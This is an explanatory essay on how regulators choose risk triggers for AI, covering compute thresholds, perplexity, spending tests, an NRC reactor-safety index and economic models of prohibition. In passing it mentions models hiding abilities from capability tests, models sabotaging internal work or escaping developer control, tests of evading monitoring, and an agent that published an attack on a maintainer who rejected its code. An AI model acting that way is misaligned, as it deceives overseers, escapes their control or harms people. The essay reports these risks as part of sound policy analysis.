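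A regulator can therefore ask anyone who proposes a restriction to show how it would reduce the risk and what it would cost, even if nobody can say how large the risk is. A cheap measure that demonstrably works can be justified even when the probability of harm is very low, but an expensive one with doubtful effects needs much better evidence that the danger is real.

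## Choosing a trigger that can be measured

A regulator can use a cut-off probability to decide when to act, but it can seldom write one into law. Suppose the invented regulator's rule covered any AI system with a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 250. A developer would have to estimate that chance before it knew whether the rule applied. With no catastrophes on record, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior. The developer would choose a prior that gave a low estimate, and a court could not easily show that the choice was wrong.

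Legislatures therefore use a proxy, a fact that outsiders can check and that tends to accompany the risk. An example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026. Its engrossed text, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, addresses "foreseeable and material" risks of catastrophe without quantifying either word. Its numerical trigger is the amount of computation a developer used to train the model.

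### Comparing proxies

A good trigger catches most dangerous systems and few harmless ones. It is also cheap to measure, hard to game and slow to go out of date. No trigger available for AI does well on all five counts.

| Trigger | Typical false alarm | Typical missed alarm | Cost to measure | Way to game it | Aging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large, harmless model | Efficiently trained model | Low | Train on a bigger model's output | Fast |
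| Developer's revenue or spending | Rich firm with safe products | Small or new firm | Low | Move work to another company | Slow |
| Capability tests | Model that does well only in tests | Model that hides an ability | High | Test half-heartedly | Fast |
| Number of users | Popular, harmless product | Dangerous model with few users | Low | Split the product | Slow |
| Incidents | Run of bad luck | First catastrophe | Moderate | Avoid looking for them | Moderate |

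A compute trigger can impose duties before a model exists, because a developer can calculate the compute for a training run before starting it. A trigger based on capability tests can apply only once there is a model to test, and one based on incidents can apply only after something has gone wrong.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, but models become too advanced for them. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

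A regulator can combine a cheap trigger with an accurate one. Suppose 200 new models appear in a year, and 10 are dangerous enough to justify the duties our hypothetical regulator imposes. Imposing the duties on a harmless model wastes $5 million, while failing to impose them on a dangerous one forgoes a net benefit of $50 million. Testing a model costs $2 million. In the last row of the table below, 60 models exceed the compute threshold.

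| Trigger (invented figures) | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Cost of tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute line | 23 | 3 | none | 265 million |
| Tests for every model | 5 | 1 | 400 million | 475 million |
| Lower compute line, then tests | 1 | 2 | 120 million | 225 million |

Using compute to decide which models to test is the cheapest option here. If each missed model cost ten times as much, that approach would cost 1.125 billion dollars, and testing every model would be cheapest at 925 million. A regulator should therefore rely less on compute to exclude models from testing when the harm is more severe.

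### Triggers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate triggers for very capable models and for sensitive uses. Under the rule for models, described in *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that it does once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

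The presumption works somewhat like the combination above, because a developer whose model is above the line can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. It considers the model's reach, among other facts, and the Act presumes that reach is high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. "Systemic risk" is broader than catastrophe as defined here, since it includes large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

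The Act's high-risk categories depend on what a system is for. They cover uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit, grading students and some police work, as well as safety components of certain products. A small program that ranks applicants can be high-risk even if its training took far fewer than 10^25 operations.

That is a sensible way to catch small harms, because the harm of a wrongly rejected application depends on the decision and hardly on the model's size. American states do much the same. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes laws in Colorado, Texas and California on automated decisions in employment, finance, health care, education and housing. Other state laws target a type of product, and Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 14 states that had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products that year. A trigger based on user numbers suits harms that grow with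 the audience. *US AI Regulation* cites California's SB 942, which requires disclosure of AI-generated content from systems with more than 1 million monthly users.

### Triggers in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, targets catastrophes. As Rijo explains, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results. A company that trains such a model and has annual revenue above 500 million dollars is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

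New York's RAISE Act originally used different definitions, but an amendment signed in March 2026 adopted the same compute line and revenue test. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the two laws as closely aligned, with some differences remaining. Illinois followed in July with a law that closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two and adds a compulsory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft bill also follows the three states closely. The 10^26 line could therefore spread further.

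| Law | Trigger | Harm it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | 10^25 operations (presumption) | Systemic risks, including catastrophe |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses and products | Harm to people from particular uses |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Catastrophic risks |

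California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
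- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere.

This threshold is much lower than that of the invented regulator, which treats a billion-dollar loss as only a serious harm. But the definition excludes some losses even larger than that. If a criminal gang used a model to steal 2 billion dollars in one attack and closely directed every step, the attack would not meet the second condition, because humans oversaw it. A million separate frauds of 2,000 dollars each would not count either, because they are not a single incident. The definition leaves both cases to other laws, such as those on fraud and computer crime.

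The low bar and rough trigger are easier to defend because the duties are fairly light. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three laws, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold therefore has to produce documents, but it can still release the model.

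*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to get right. If the aim is to gather evidence, there is reason to set the threshold low, because the state loses information as well as protection when the law misses a model. A law that could block a release would need a more accurate trigger.

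### How a fixed compute line ages

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The first was GPT-4 in March 2023. By June 2025 there were 33, from 12 developers, which is an average of about 15 new models a year. Even if that rate did not increase, the total would reach about 55 by the end of 2026.

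The same threshold can miss capable models, because developers also learn to get more from each operation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for the rules not covering an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

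In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting later training does not bring those models above California's threshold. A reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may still exceed it.

An invented example shows both effects together. Suppose developers release 100 notable models a year. In the first year, the typical model uses 3 × 10^23 operations, and about two thirds are within a factor of ten of that. A model needs 10^25 operations to gain a dangerous ability, so the regulator sets the threshold there. Each year after that, typical compute rises by a factor of 3.2, and the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls by the same factor.

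| Year | Models above the line | Models with the dangerous ability | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 | 15 |
| 3 | 31 | 69 | 38 |
| 4 | 50 | 93 | 43 |

By the fourth year the line covers seven times as many models as at first and still misses almost half of the dangerous ones.

Whether the regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To keep covering every model with the original dangerous ability, the regulator would have to lower it to 3 × 10^23 by the fourth year. To keep covering only the seven largest models, it would have to raise it to 3 × 10^26, a thousand times the first figure. The first aim seems right for an ability such as helping to make a biological weapon, which stays dangerous however many models have it. The second is easier to justify where defenders also benefit from new models, as in cybersecurity. The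 EU has combined the two, since its definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models while its presumption stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

The same question is in dispute in the United States. Anthropic supported California's threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill that uses the lower threshold. He thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Compute gets cheaper, so any fixed threshold will eventually cover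 smaller companies. Limiting the duties to companies with large revenues would solve much of this problem.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that accounts for better training methods. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

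Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. It applies to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

Researchers also call this figure the pretraining loss, and lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent.

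A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify a figure for the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

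Perplexity improves on compute in one respect, because it does not change when a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

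| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can probably do, but not the most. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarizes Anthropic's concern that developers under a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the time to find better training methods.

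Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, they depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Measuring loss per character would solve the token problem, but a regulator would still need a test text that no developer had trained on. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code. Sharing that code as a common test would reveal it to other developers and let them train on it.

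Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check them. These measures are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but harder to define in law. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as AI improving itself, and doubts that a ban could work without a clear answer.

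The two companies disagree less than the headlines imply, since, by Kaplan's account, Pachocki's limits would be based on "loss and other measurements". If Kaplan is right about what loss measures, a regulator could bring a model under the rule because of its very low loss alone, but could not exempt a model just because its loss is high.

### Regulating the developer

A law can instead apply to companies and cover all of their advanced work. The frontier laws in the three states do this in part, through their revenue test. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would go further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that its strictest rules would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion, including pay, on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

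The best argument for this approach is that some of the danger arises before there is any product to regulate. A company may use an unreleased model to write its software and run its experiments, and the model could sabotage that work or escape. Protection against this depends on the company's security, monitoring and management, which cover all its models. The Illinois text accordingly requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

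A test of total activity is also harder to avoid by dividing up the work. Suppose a developer trains five models with 4 × 10^25 operations each. None reaches 10^26, so California's rules do not cover them, although together they took 2 × 10^26. A billion-dollar spending test would cover any company that spent that much and had at least one training run above 10^25 operations.

Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose. A startup that had raised 5 billion dollars but had no revenue would not count as a large developer under the state laws, however much compute it used. Revenue does indicate what a company can afford, so it is more useful for deciding how much paperwork to require.

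Any developer test will miss small companies that find a cheap way to produce a dangerous ability, and people who modify a powerful model that someone else has published. To address catastrophic risks, a regulator therefore still needs a way to cover individual models, preferably through capability tests. A developer test is a poor choice for small harms, because a company with ten employees can sell a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants.

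## Testing a threshold by simulation before it binds

A regulator that has chosen a trigger doesn't know how often the trigger will raise false alarms or miss real dangers. Past records seldom show this, because nobody knows for certain which firms were unsafe. The regulator can estimate both error rates in a simulation, because it decides in advance which simulated firms are unsafe.

Suppose the invented regulator plans to inspect any AI developer that reports three or more failures of its safeguards in a year. It can test the rule in four steps:

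1. Invent 1,000 developers. Of these, 950 are sound and average one failure a year, and 50 are unsafe and average five.
2. Draw each developer's failures for the year from a Poisson distribution with that average.
3. Apply the rule to those numbers alone, as an inspector would have to.
4. Count the sound developers inspected and the unsafe ones missed, and repeat for many simulated years.

The table gives the average results for four versions of the rule.

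| Failures that lead to an inspection | Sound developers inspected | Unsafe developers missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 251 | 2 | 84 percent |
| 3 or more | 76 | 6 | 64 percent |
| 4 or more | 18 | 13 | 33 percent |
| 5 or more | 3 | 22 | 11 percent |

If missing an unsafe developer is ten times as bad as inspecting a sound one, three is the best threshold, even though almost two thirds of the alarms it triggers are false. This rule is simple enough to work out with a formula, but simulation becomes useful when a rule combines many measurements.

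### An index of reactor safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested a rule of that kind in the early 2000s. Its Mitigating Systems Performance Index covers equipment that keeps a reactor fault from turning into an accident, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps. NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) describes the trial.

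The index approximates how much the equipment's recent record has changed the yearly frequency of core damage, compared with normal performance. Each type of equipment contributes

importance × (current chance of failure − normal chance of failure),

where importance is the rise in core damage frequency for each unit of increase in the chance of failure. NRC adds a similar term for time out of service. A system is "green" up to an increase of 1 in a million a year and "white" above that, which may bring closer oversight. The sum is accurate for small changes but too low when several pieces of equipment that back each other up get worse together.

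To estimate the current chance of failure, NRC updates a constrained noninformative prior with the last three years of data. For an emergency generator, which normally fails to start about once in 200 attempts, the prior is worth roughly half a failure in 98 attempts. Suppose a plant starts its generators 72 times in three years. The estimated chance of failure is then

(0.492 + failures) ÷ (98.4 + 72),

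or 0.29 percent after no failures, 0.88 percent after one and 1.46 percent after two. If each extra percentage point adds 3 in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage (an invented figure), the index is −0.6, 1.1 or 2.9 in a million. One failure is enough to turn the system white.

NRC chose this prior after earlier research had compared three ways of estimating the failure rate on plants in a known condition. Dividing failures by attempts gave too many false alarms, because a single chance failure changes the result so much. A prior based on the spread of long-run averages across the industry missed too many real declines. The constrained prior fell between the two. Five failures in the same 72 starts give an estimate of 6.9 percent by simple division, 3.2 percent with the constrained prior, and 0.7 percent with a hypothetical industry prior worth 10 failures in 2,000 attempts. NRC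 thought a mixture of two priors might do better still but was not yet ready to use one.

### What the pilot found

The pilot lasted 12 months and covered 20 reactor units. Their operators submitted data for six months from September 2002, and the NRC analyzed the results for another six months.

The analysis first showed that the draft index's baseline failure rates were too high. They came mostly from the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, and they predicted 177 failures at the pilot plants over three years in which only 72 occurred. A plant in decline could therefore still look better than average. NRC recommended using rates from 1999 to 2001, which predicted about 84 failures.

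The index was also far too sensitive for some systems and hardly responded for others. In 17 to 24 percent of systems, at least one type of equipment could trigger an alarm with a single failure above the normal number. In about 11 percent, every type of equipment needed more than 20 failures to trigger one. NRC proposed a correction for each problem.

### The frontstop

The *frontstop* caps the amount that the single most serious failure in three years can add to the index at 0.5 in a million. It applies only to the boundary between green and white, and it doesn't apply to a failure that adds more than 10 in a million. In the generator example, the first failure would add 1.8 in a million without the cap. With the cap, the index after one failure is −0.1 in a million, so the system stays green. After two failures, the index is 1.6 in a million even with the cap, so the system turns white.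 NRC then removes the cap and records the full 2.9 in a million.

NRC wanted the frontstop to prevent false alarms without causing more real problems to be missed, but in this example it can't do both. A normal generator has a 30 percent chance of failing at least once in 72 starts but only a 5 percent chance of failing twice or more, so the frontstop removes most of the false alarms. But if the generator had become five times as likely to fail, the frontstop would raise the chance of missing the problem from 16 percent to 46 percent.

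In one case from the pilot, the emergency generators at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed four times in the third quarter of 2002, when about 2.3 failures would have been normal for three years. The index was 2.8 in a million without the frontstop. With it, the index was about 0.8 in a million, which is green. NRC had separately rated one of those failures white. The agency described the index as "near-WHITE" and calculated that one more failure, or about 40 more hours out of service, could have turned it white.

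### The backstop

The *backstop* is a number of failures at which a system turns white regardless of its index. Equipment with several backups has little effect on the calculated risk, so it can fail repeatedly without moving the index. NRC acts anyway because so many failures may indicate a problem, such as poor maintenance, that also affects other systems.

To set the backstop, NRC pooled 2,388 estimates of failure rates at individual plants and divided each by the industry average. It called a rate "degraded" if it was more than five times the average, as 30 of them (1.3 percent) were. It then calculated how many failures normal and degraded equipment would produce, and chose the smallest backstop for which the chance of a false alarm was at most 1 percent and at most 5 percent of alarms would be false.

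The second condition turned out to be the stricter one in every case. Degraded equipment is so rare that a rule with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm would be wrong in 44 percent of its alarms, even if it caught every degraded case. The result is close to

backstop = 4.65 × expected failures + 4.2,

rounded to a whole number. Equipment expected to fail 0.6 times in three years would have a backstop of seven.

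At San Onofre 2 in California, seawater pumps failed six times in two years while the index stayed slightly below zero. The backstop was seven failures, so one more would have turned the system white. About a third of the 100 systems in the pilot would have reached their backstop before their index triggered an alarm. But the NRC reports that the backstop would rarely apply, as confirmed by simulation, because few systems ever have that many failures.

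### Simulating bad data

A rule that works on perfect data may fail on the data companies submit. The pilot plants had made various errors, including counting some failures more than once, so NRC tested how different mistakes would affect the index.

For each of 509 valves, NRC simulated 1,000 three-year records in which the operator had forgotten to include that valve. Omitting even the most important valve changed the index by less than 0.05 in a million in 95 percent of runs. Reporting twice the true number of starts or running hours changed it by up to 0.75 in a million at the same level of confidence. Leaving out a failure had the largest effect. When NRC added one failure to each type of equipment in the real data, the corrected index rose by as much as 3.3 in a million, more than three times the amount needed for an alarm. A regulator with a similar rule should therefore spend most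 of its auditing effort looking for unreported failures.

The index has since replaced NRC's older indicators of equipment downtime. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that performance indicators help determine how closely the agency oversees each plant. The agency uses them alongside inspections, and they do not cover every aspect of safety. According to NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended eliminating the index in 2026.

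### Testing a rule on real AI incidents

AI regulators lack the equipment records that made NRC's calculations possible. They can instead apply a draft rule to real events and see whether the results make sense. NRC did this with its first set of indicators, using 17 reactors that its managers had already rated. The indicators generally separated the best plants from the worst but worked less well for average ones. Some of the poorly rated plants had design problems that no indicator measured.

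Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested a rule for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew eight criteria from AI laws and from incident rules in other industries, and arranged them in a flowchart. An assessor checks whether:

1. AI helped to cause the incident;
2. the incident is within the rule's scope;
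3. it requires immediate escalation, as when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control;
4. it is part of a pattern;
5. the harm is severe;
6. the harm is spreading across borders;
7. the harm is irreversible;
8. it was a near miss that could happen elsewhere.

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert or discards it.

The rule escalated five of ten documented incidents, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and the mass production of sexualized images of real people with xAI's Grok. Two led to alerts, one about an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and the other about an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

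The rule discarded the remaining three. One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. Gomez and colleagues found that the rule would escalate the case immediately if AI had helped to make the poison, and asked whether such cases should be held for investigation instead of discarded. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, which would have been the most severe of the ten incidents but fell outside the rule's scope. The third was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT, but the company allegedly did not alert the police. This case was discarded because the AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause of the attack.

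Some of the successes were also fragile. The severity scale had no suitable category for psychological harm or loss of dignity, so the Grok images did not count as severe in any single category, although users were making about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of three of the five escalated incidents. For example, it attributes the escalation of the Grok case to severity in one place and to cross-border spread in another. If a rule's designers give conflicting reasons for its results, officials under time pressure will probably apply it inconsistently.

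Gomez and colleagues picked their ten cases to cover different risks and difficult cases, so the results can show that a gap exists but not how often the rule would fail. One severe incident outside the scope is enough to prove a gap. Even if the ten had been a random sample of incidents that deserved escalation, discarding three would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The set also included no routine minor incidents, so it could not be used to measure false alarms. Unlike simulated firms, real incidents have no known right answer, so someone could reasonably argue that the rule was right to discard all three.

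### Hazards outside the model

In a simulation, the right answers are known only because someone chose them, and those choices may be wrong. If unsafe developers averaged three failures a year instead of five, the hypothetical regulator's rule would miss 21 of the 50 instead of 6. The regulator can guard against a wrong failure rate by repeating the test with different numbers, but changing the numbers can't account for a kind of failure that the model leaves out.

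Such a failure occurred during NRC's pilot period. In 2001, workers who took apart an emergency generator at the Surry plant in Virginia found failed piston rings, so the generator could not have run for as long as an accident would require. The index did not reflect the problem because it excludes conditions that routine tests cannot reveal. Inspectors rated the problem white, but a later analysis suggested yellow, a more serious rating. If NRC had simulated thousands of plants whose generators failed only in ways that routine tests detect, the index could have performed well for every plant.

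The index relies on inspectors to find such problems, but recent and proposed changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a trigger based on capability tests. If the tests detect every dangerous model in its simulation, the trigger will look almost perfect, whether or not real models can recognize a test and hide what they can do. The regulator should therefore ask people who did not design the rule to add dangers to the simulation, including some that the tests would miss.

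## Choosing between prohibition, a graduated limit and no rule

Once a regulator has a trigger that works, it has to decide whether to prohibit a system that sets it off, allow the system within limits or leave it alone. Herzog (2024) argues in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* that existential risks call for either prohibition or no regulation at all. He counts major catastrophes as existential risks, along with human extinction. For "normal" risks, he thinks the regulator should weigh benefits against harm. If he is right, laws like California's are a mistake, because they neither ban powerful models nor ignore them.

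### Herzog's model

In the model, a public authority chooses how intensively the economy uses AI, L, at every moment until a final date, T. Using more AI raises a benefit, U, by less and less, and raises the harm from risk, P, by more and more. A welfare function, W(U, P), combines the two. It rises with the benefit and falls with the harm. AI use also runs down a stock that Herzog calls economic stability, S, which must not end below zero. The authority therefore has to

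maximize the total of W(U(L), P(L)) from 0 to T, while S falls at the rate L.

Economists call this a control problem, because the solution is a whole path over time. Here the path is simple. AI use should rise until

W_U × U′(L) + W_P × P′(L) = 0,

which means that the welfare gained from a little more AI equals the welfare lost to the extra risk. The result is an intermediate level of AI use, and this is Herzog's rule for normal risks.

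For existential risks, Herzog lets the risk accumulate and adds a variable, A, for protection, which he calls insurance:

change in P = αL − βA − γP
change in S = −A − L

AI use adds to the risk, protection reduces it, and a share γ of it fades by itself. The *efficacy* of regulation, β, is the amount of risk that each unit of protection removes. Protection can be anything from zero to a fixed maximum, and each unit uses up one unit of stability. If v is the value of having one unit less risk and s is the value of one unit of stability, protection adds

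A × (βv − s)

to what the authority is maximizing. When βv is larger than s, every unit of protection is worth more than it costs, so the authority should buy the maximum. When βv is smaller, it should buy none.

Efficacy is the most useful part of the model. It plays the same role that the share of risk removed plays in the formula for the cut-off probability. Herzog concludes from its importance that rules for global AI services have to apply internationally.

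### Where the all-or-nothing answer comes from

The answer is all or nothing because protection enters the equations linearly, so the hundredth unit costs as much as the first and removes as much risk. Such a model gives extreme answers however severe the risk is. Suppose the invented regulator could prevent small harms, which cost $1 million each, for a constant $400,000 apiece. It should then prevent all 50 a year. If preventing each one cost a constant $1.2 million, it should prevent none.

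Protection usually gets more expensive as the easy measures run out, so a more severe catastrophe can justify a stricter limit without justifying a ban. Suppose the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and each halving of the risk costs $200 million a year. The first halving averts $500 million of expected loss a year and the second $250 million. The third would avert only $125 million, less than it costs, so the regulator should stop after two, leaving a quarter of the risk. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the regulator should pay for five halvings, leaving about 3 percent of the risk.

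The same holds when the danger is extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, with diminishing returns. The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which removes two thirds of the removable risk. Jones also varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. In about a third of them, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

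Even with constant costs, Herzog's proof rules out partial protection only if it lasts until the final date. The model counts no harm after that date, so protection loses its value as the date approaches. The authority could still hold protection at a partial level for much of the period, keeping the risk steady, and then drop the protection near the end.

The model also does not lead to a prohibition. A ban on AI would mean setting AI use, L, to zero, which Herzog rules out by assumption before solving the problem. The all-or-nothing result applies to protection, while AI use stays at an intermediate level even in the version for existential risks. Banning the most dangerous applications may still be right, but the case for it has to rest on arguments from outside the model.

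### The simulated probabilities

Herzog also estimates the size of the normal risks, starting with US total factor productivity from 1950 to 2034. This is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Herzog fits a curve to its growth and uses a Bayesian time-series model to estimate a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.8 percent a year. Because the theory links AI use to changes in economic stability, Herzog uses productivity growth as a proxy for those changes and converts the growth rates into probabilities of harm from AI. By 2100, these are 0.002 percent in the low scenario, 0.004 percent in the middle scenario and 0.006 percent in the high scenario.

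To turn the probabilities into money, Herzog uses the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. At $9 million for each of 8 billion people, the total is $72 quadrillion. The expected costs are then

0.00002 × 72 quadrillion = $1.44 trillion (low)
0.00004 × 72 quadrillion = $2.88 trillion (middle)
0.00006 × 72 quadrillion = $4.32 trillion (high).

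This calculation uses no evidence of harm, so the probabilities would be the same whether every AI system had proved harmless or several had already caused disasters, as long as US productivity had grown at the same rate.

The $72 quadrillion loss is the monetary value assigned to everyone's death, and a 0.006 percent chance of everyone dying means 480,000 expected deaths by 2100. By Herzog's own definitions this is an existential risk, to which the trade-off is not supposed to apply.

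The result depends almost entirely on the probability. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, Herzog's formula gives $3.6 quadrillion, about 34 times the world's yearly output.

Herzog compares the highest loss estimate, $4.32 trillion, with world output of $105 trillion, expects the benefits of AI to be larger than the losses, and recommends little or no regulation for all but the highest-risk applications. But most rules leave most of the benefits in place, so a rule's cost should be compared with the losses it averts. Spread over 76 years, $4.32 trillion is about $57 billion a year. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $5.7 billion a year worldwide, so Herzog's highest figure, taken at face value, supports inexpensive rules.

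### When damage rises steeply

A better reason for a hard limit comes from Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which compares putting a price on a harmful activity, for example by taxing it, with fixing the quantity allowed. With perfect information, the two give the same result. When the regulator is unsure what it costs firms to cut back, a tax leaves the amount of harm uncertain and a cap leaves the cost uncertain.

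Suppose a regulator wants AI companies to cut a risky activity by 10 units. It expects the tenth unit to cost them $50 million and prevent $50 million of harm. Each further unit costs $5 million more than the one before. Costs may turn out to be $10 million higher for every unit or $10 million lower for every unit, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

Under a cap, the companies cut 10 units either way. Under a tax of $50 million a unit, they cut until the next unit would cost more than the tax, which means 8 units if costs are high and 12 if they are low. How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm changes. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the tax, rewritten for this case, is

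σ² × (c − d) ÷ (2c²).

Here σ² is the variance of the cost (10² = 100), c is the rise in cost with each further unit (5), and d is the fall in the harm that each further unit prevents.

| Fall in harm prevented per further unit (d) | Better instrument | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Tax | $8 million |
| $5 million | Neither | 0 |
| $20 million | Cap | $30 million |

When d is 20 and costs are high, companies leave two units uncut. This saves $110 million, but cutting those units would have prevented $140 million of harm. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to fly is wasteful because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might produce too few planes.

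Fraud probably grows roughly in line with the number of people using an AI tool to commit it, so a charge could work well. The danger from a model's abilities may jump once the model can do the last difficult step of making a weapon, and a limit below that point is then much safer than a charge. Weitzman also found that prices gain an advantage when many producers have independent costs, which fits the thousands of firms that cause small harms better than the few that train frontier models. He notes that it can be hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of a mine but easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an inspector could more easily check for a required safeguard than measure and tax a developer's contribution to catastrophic risk.

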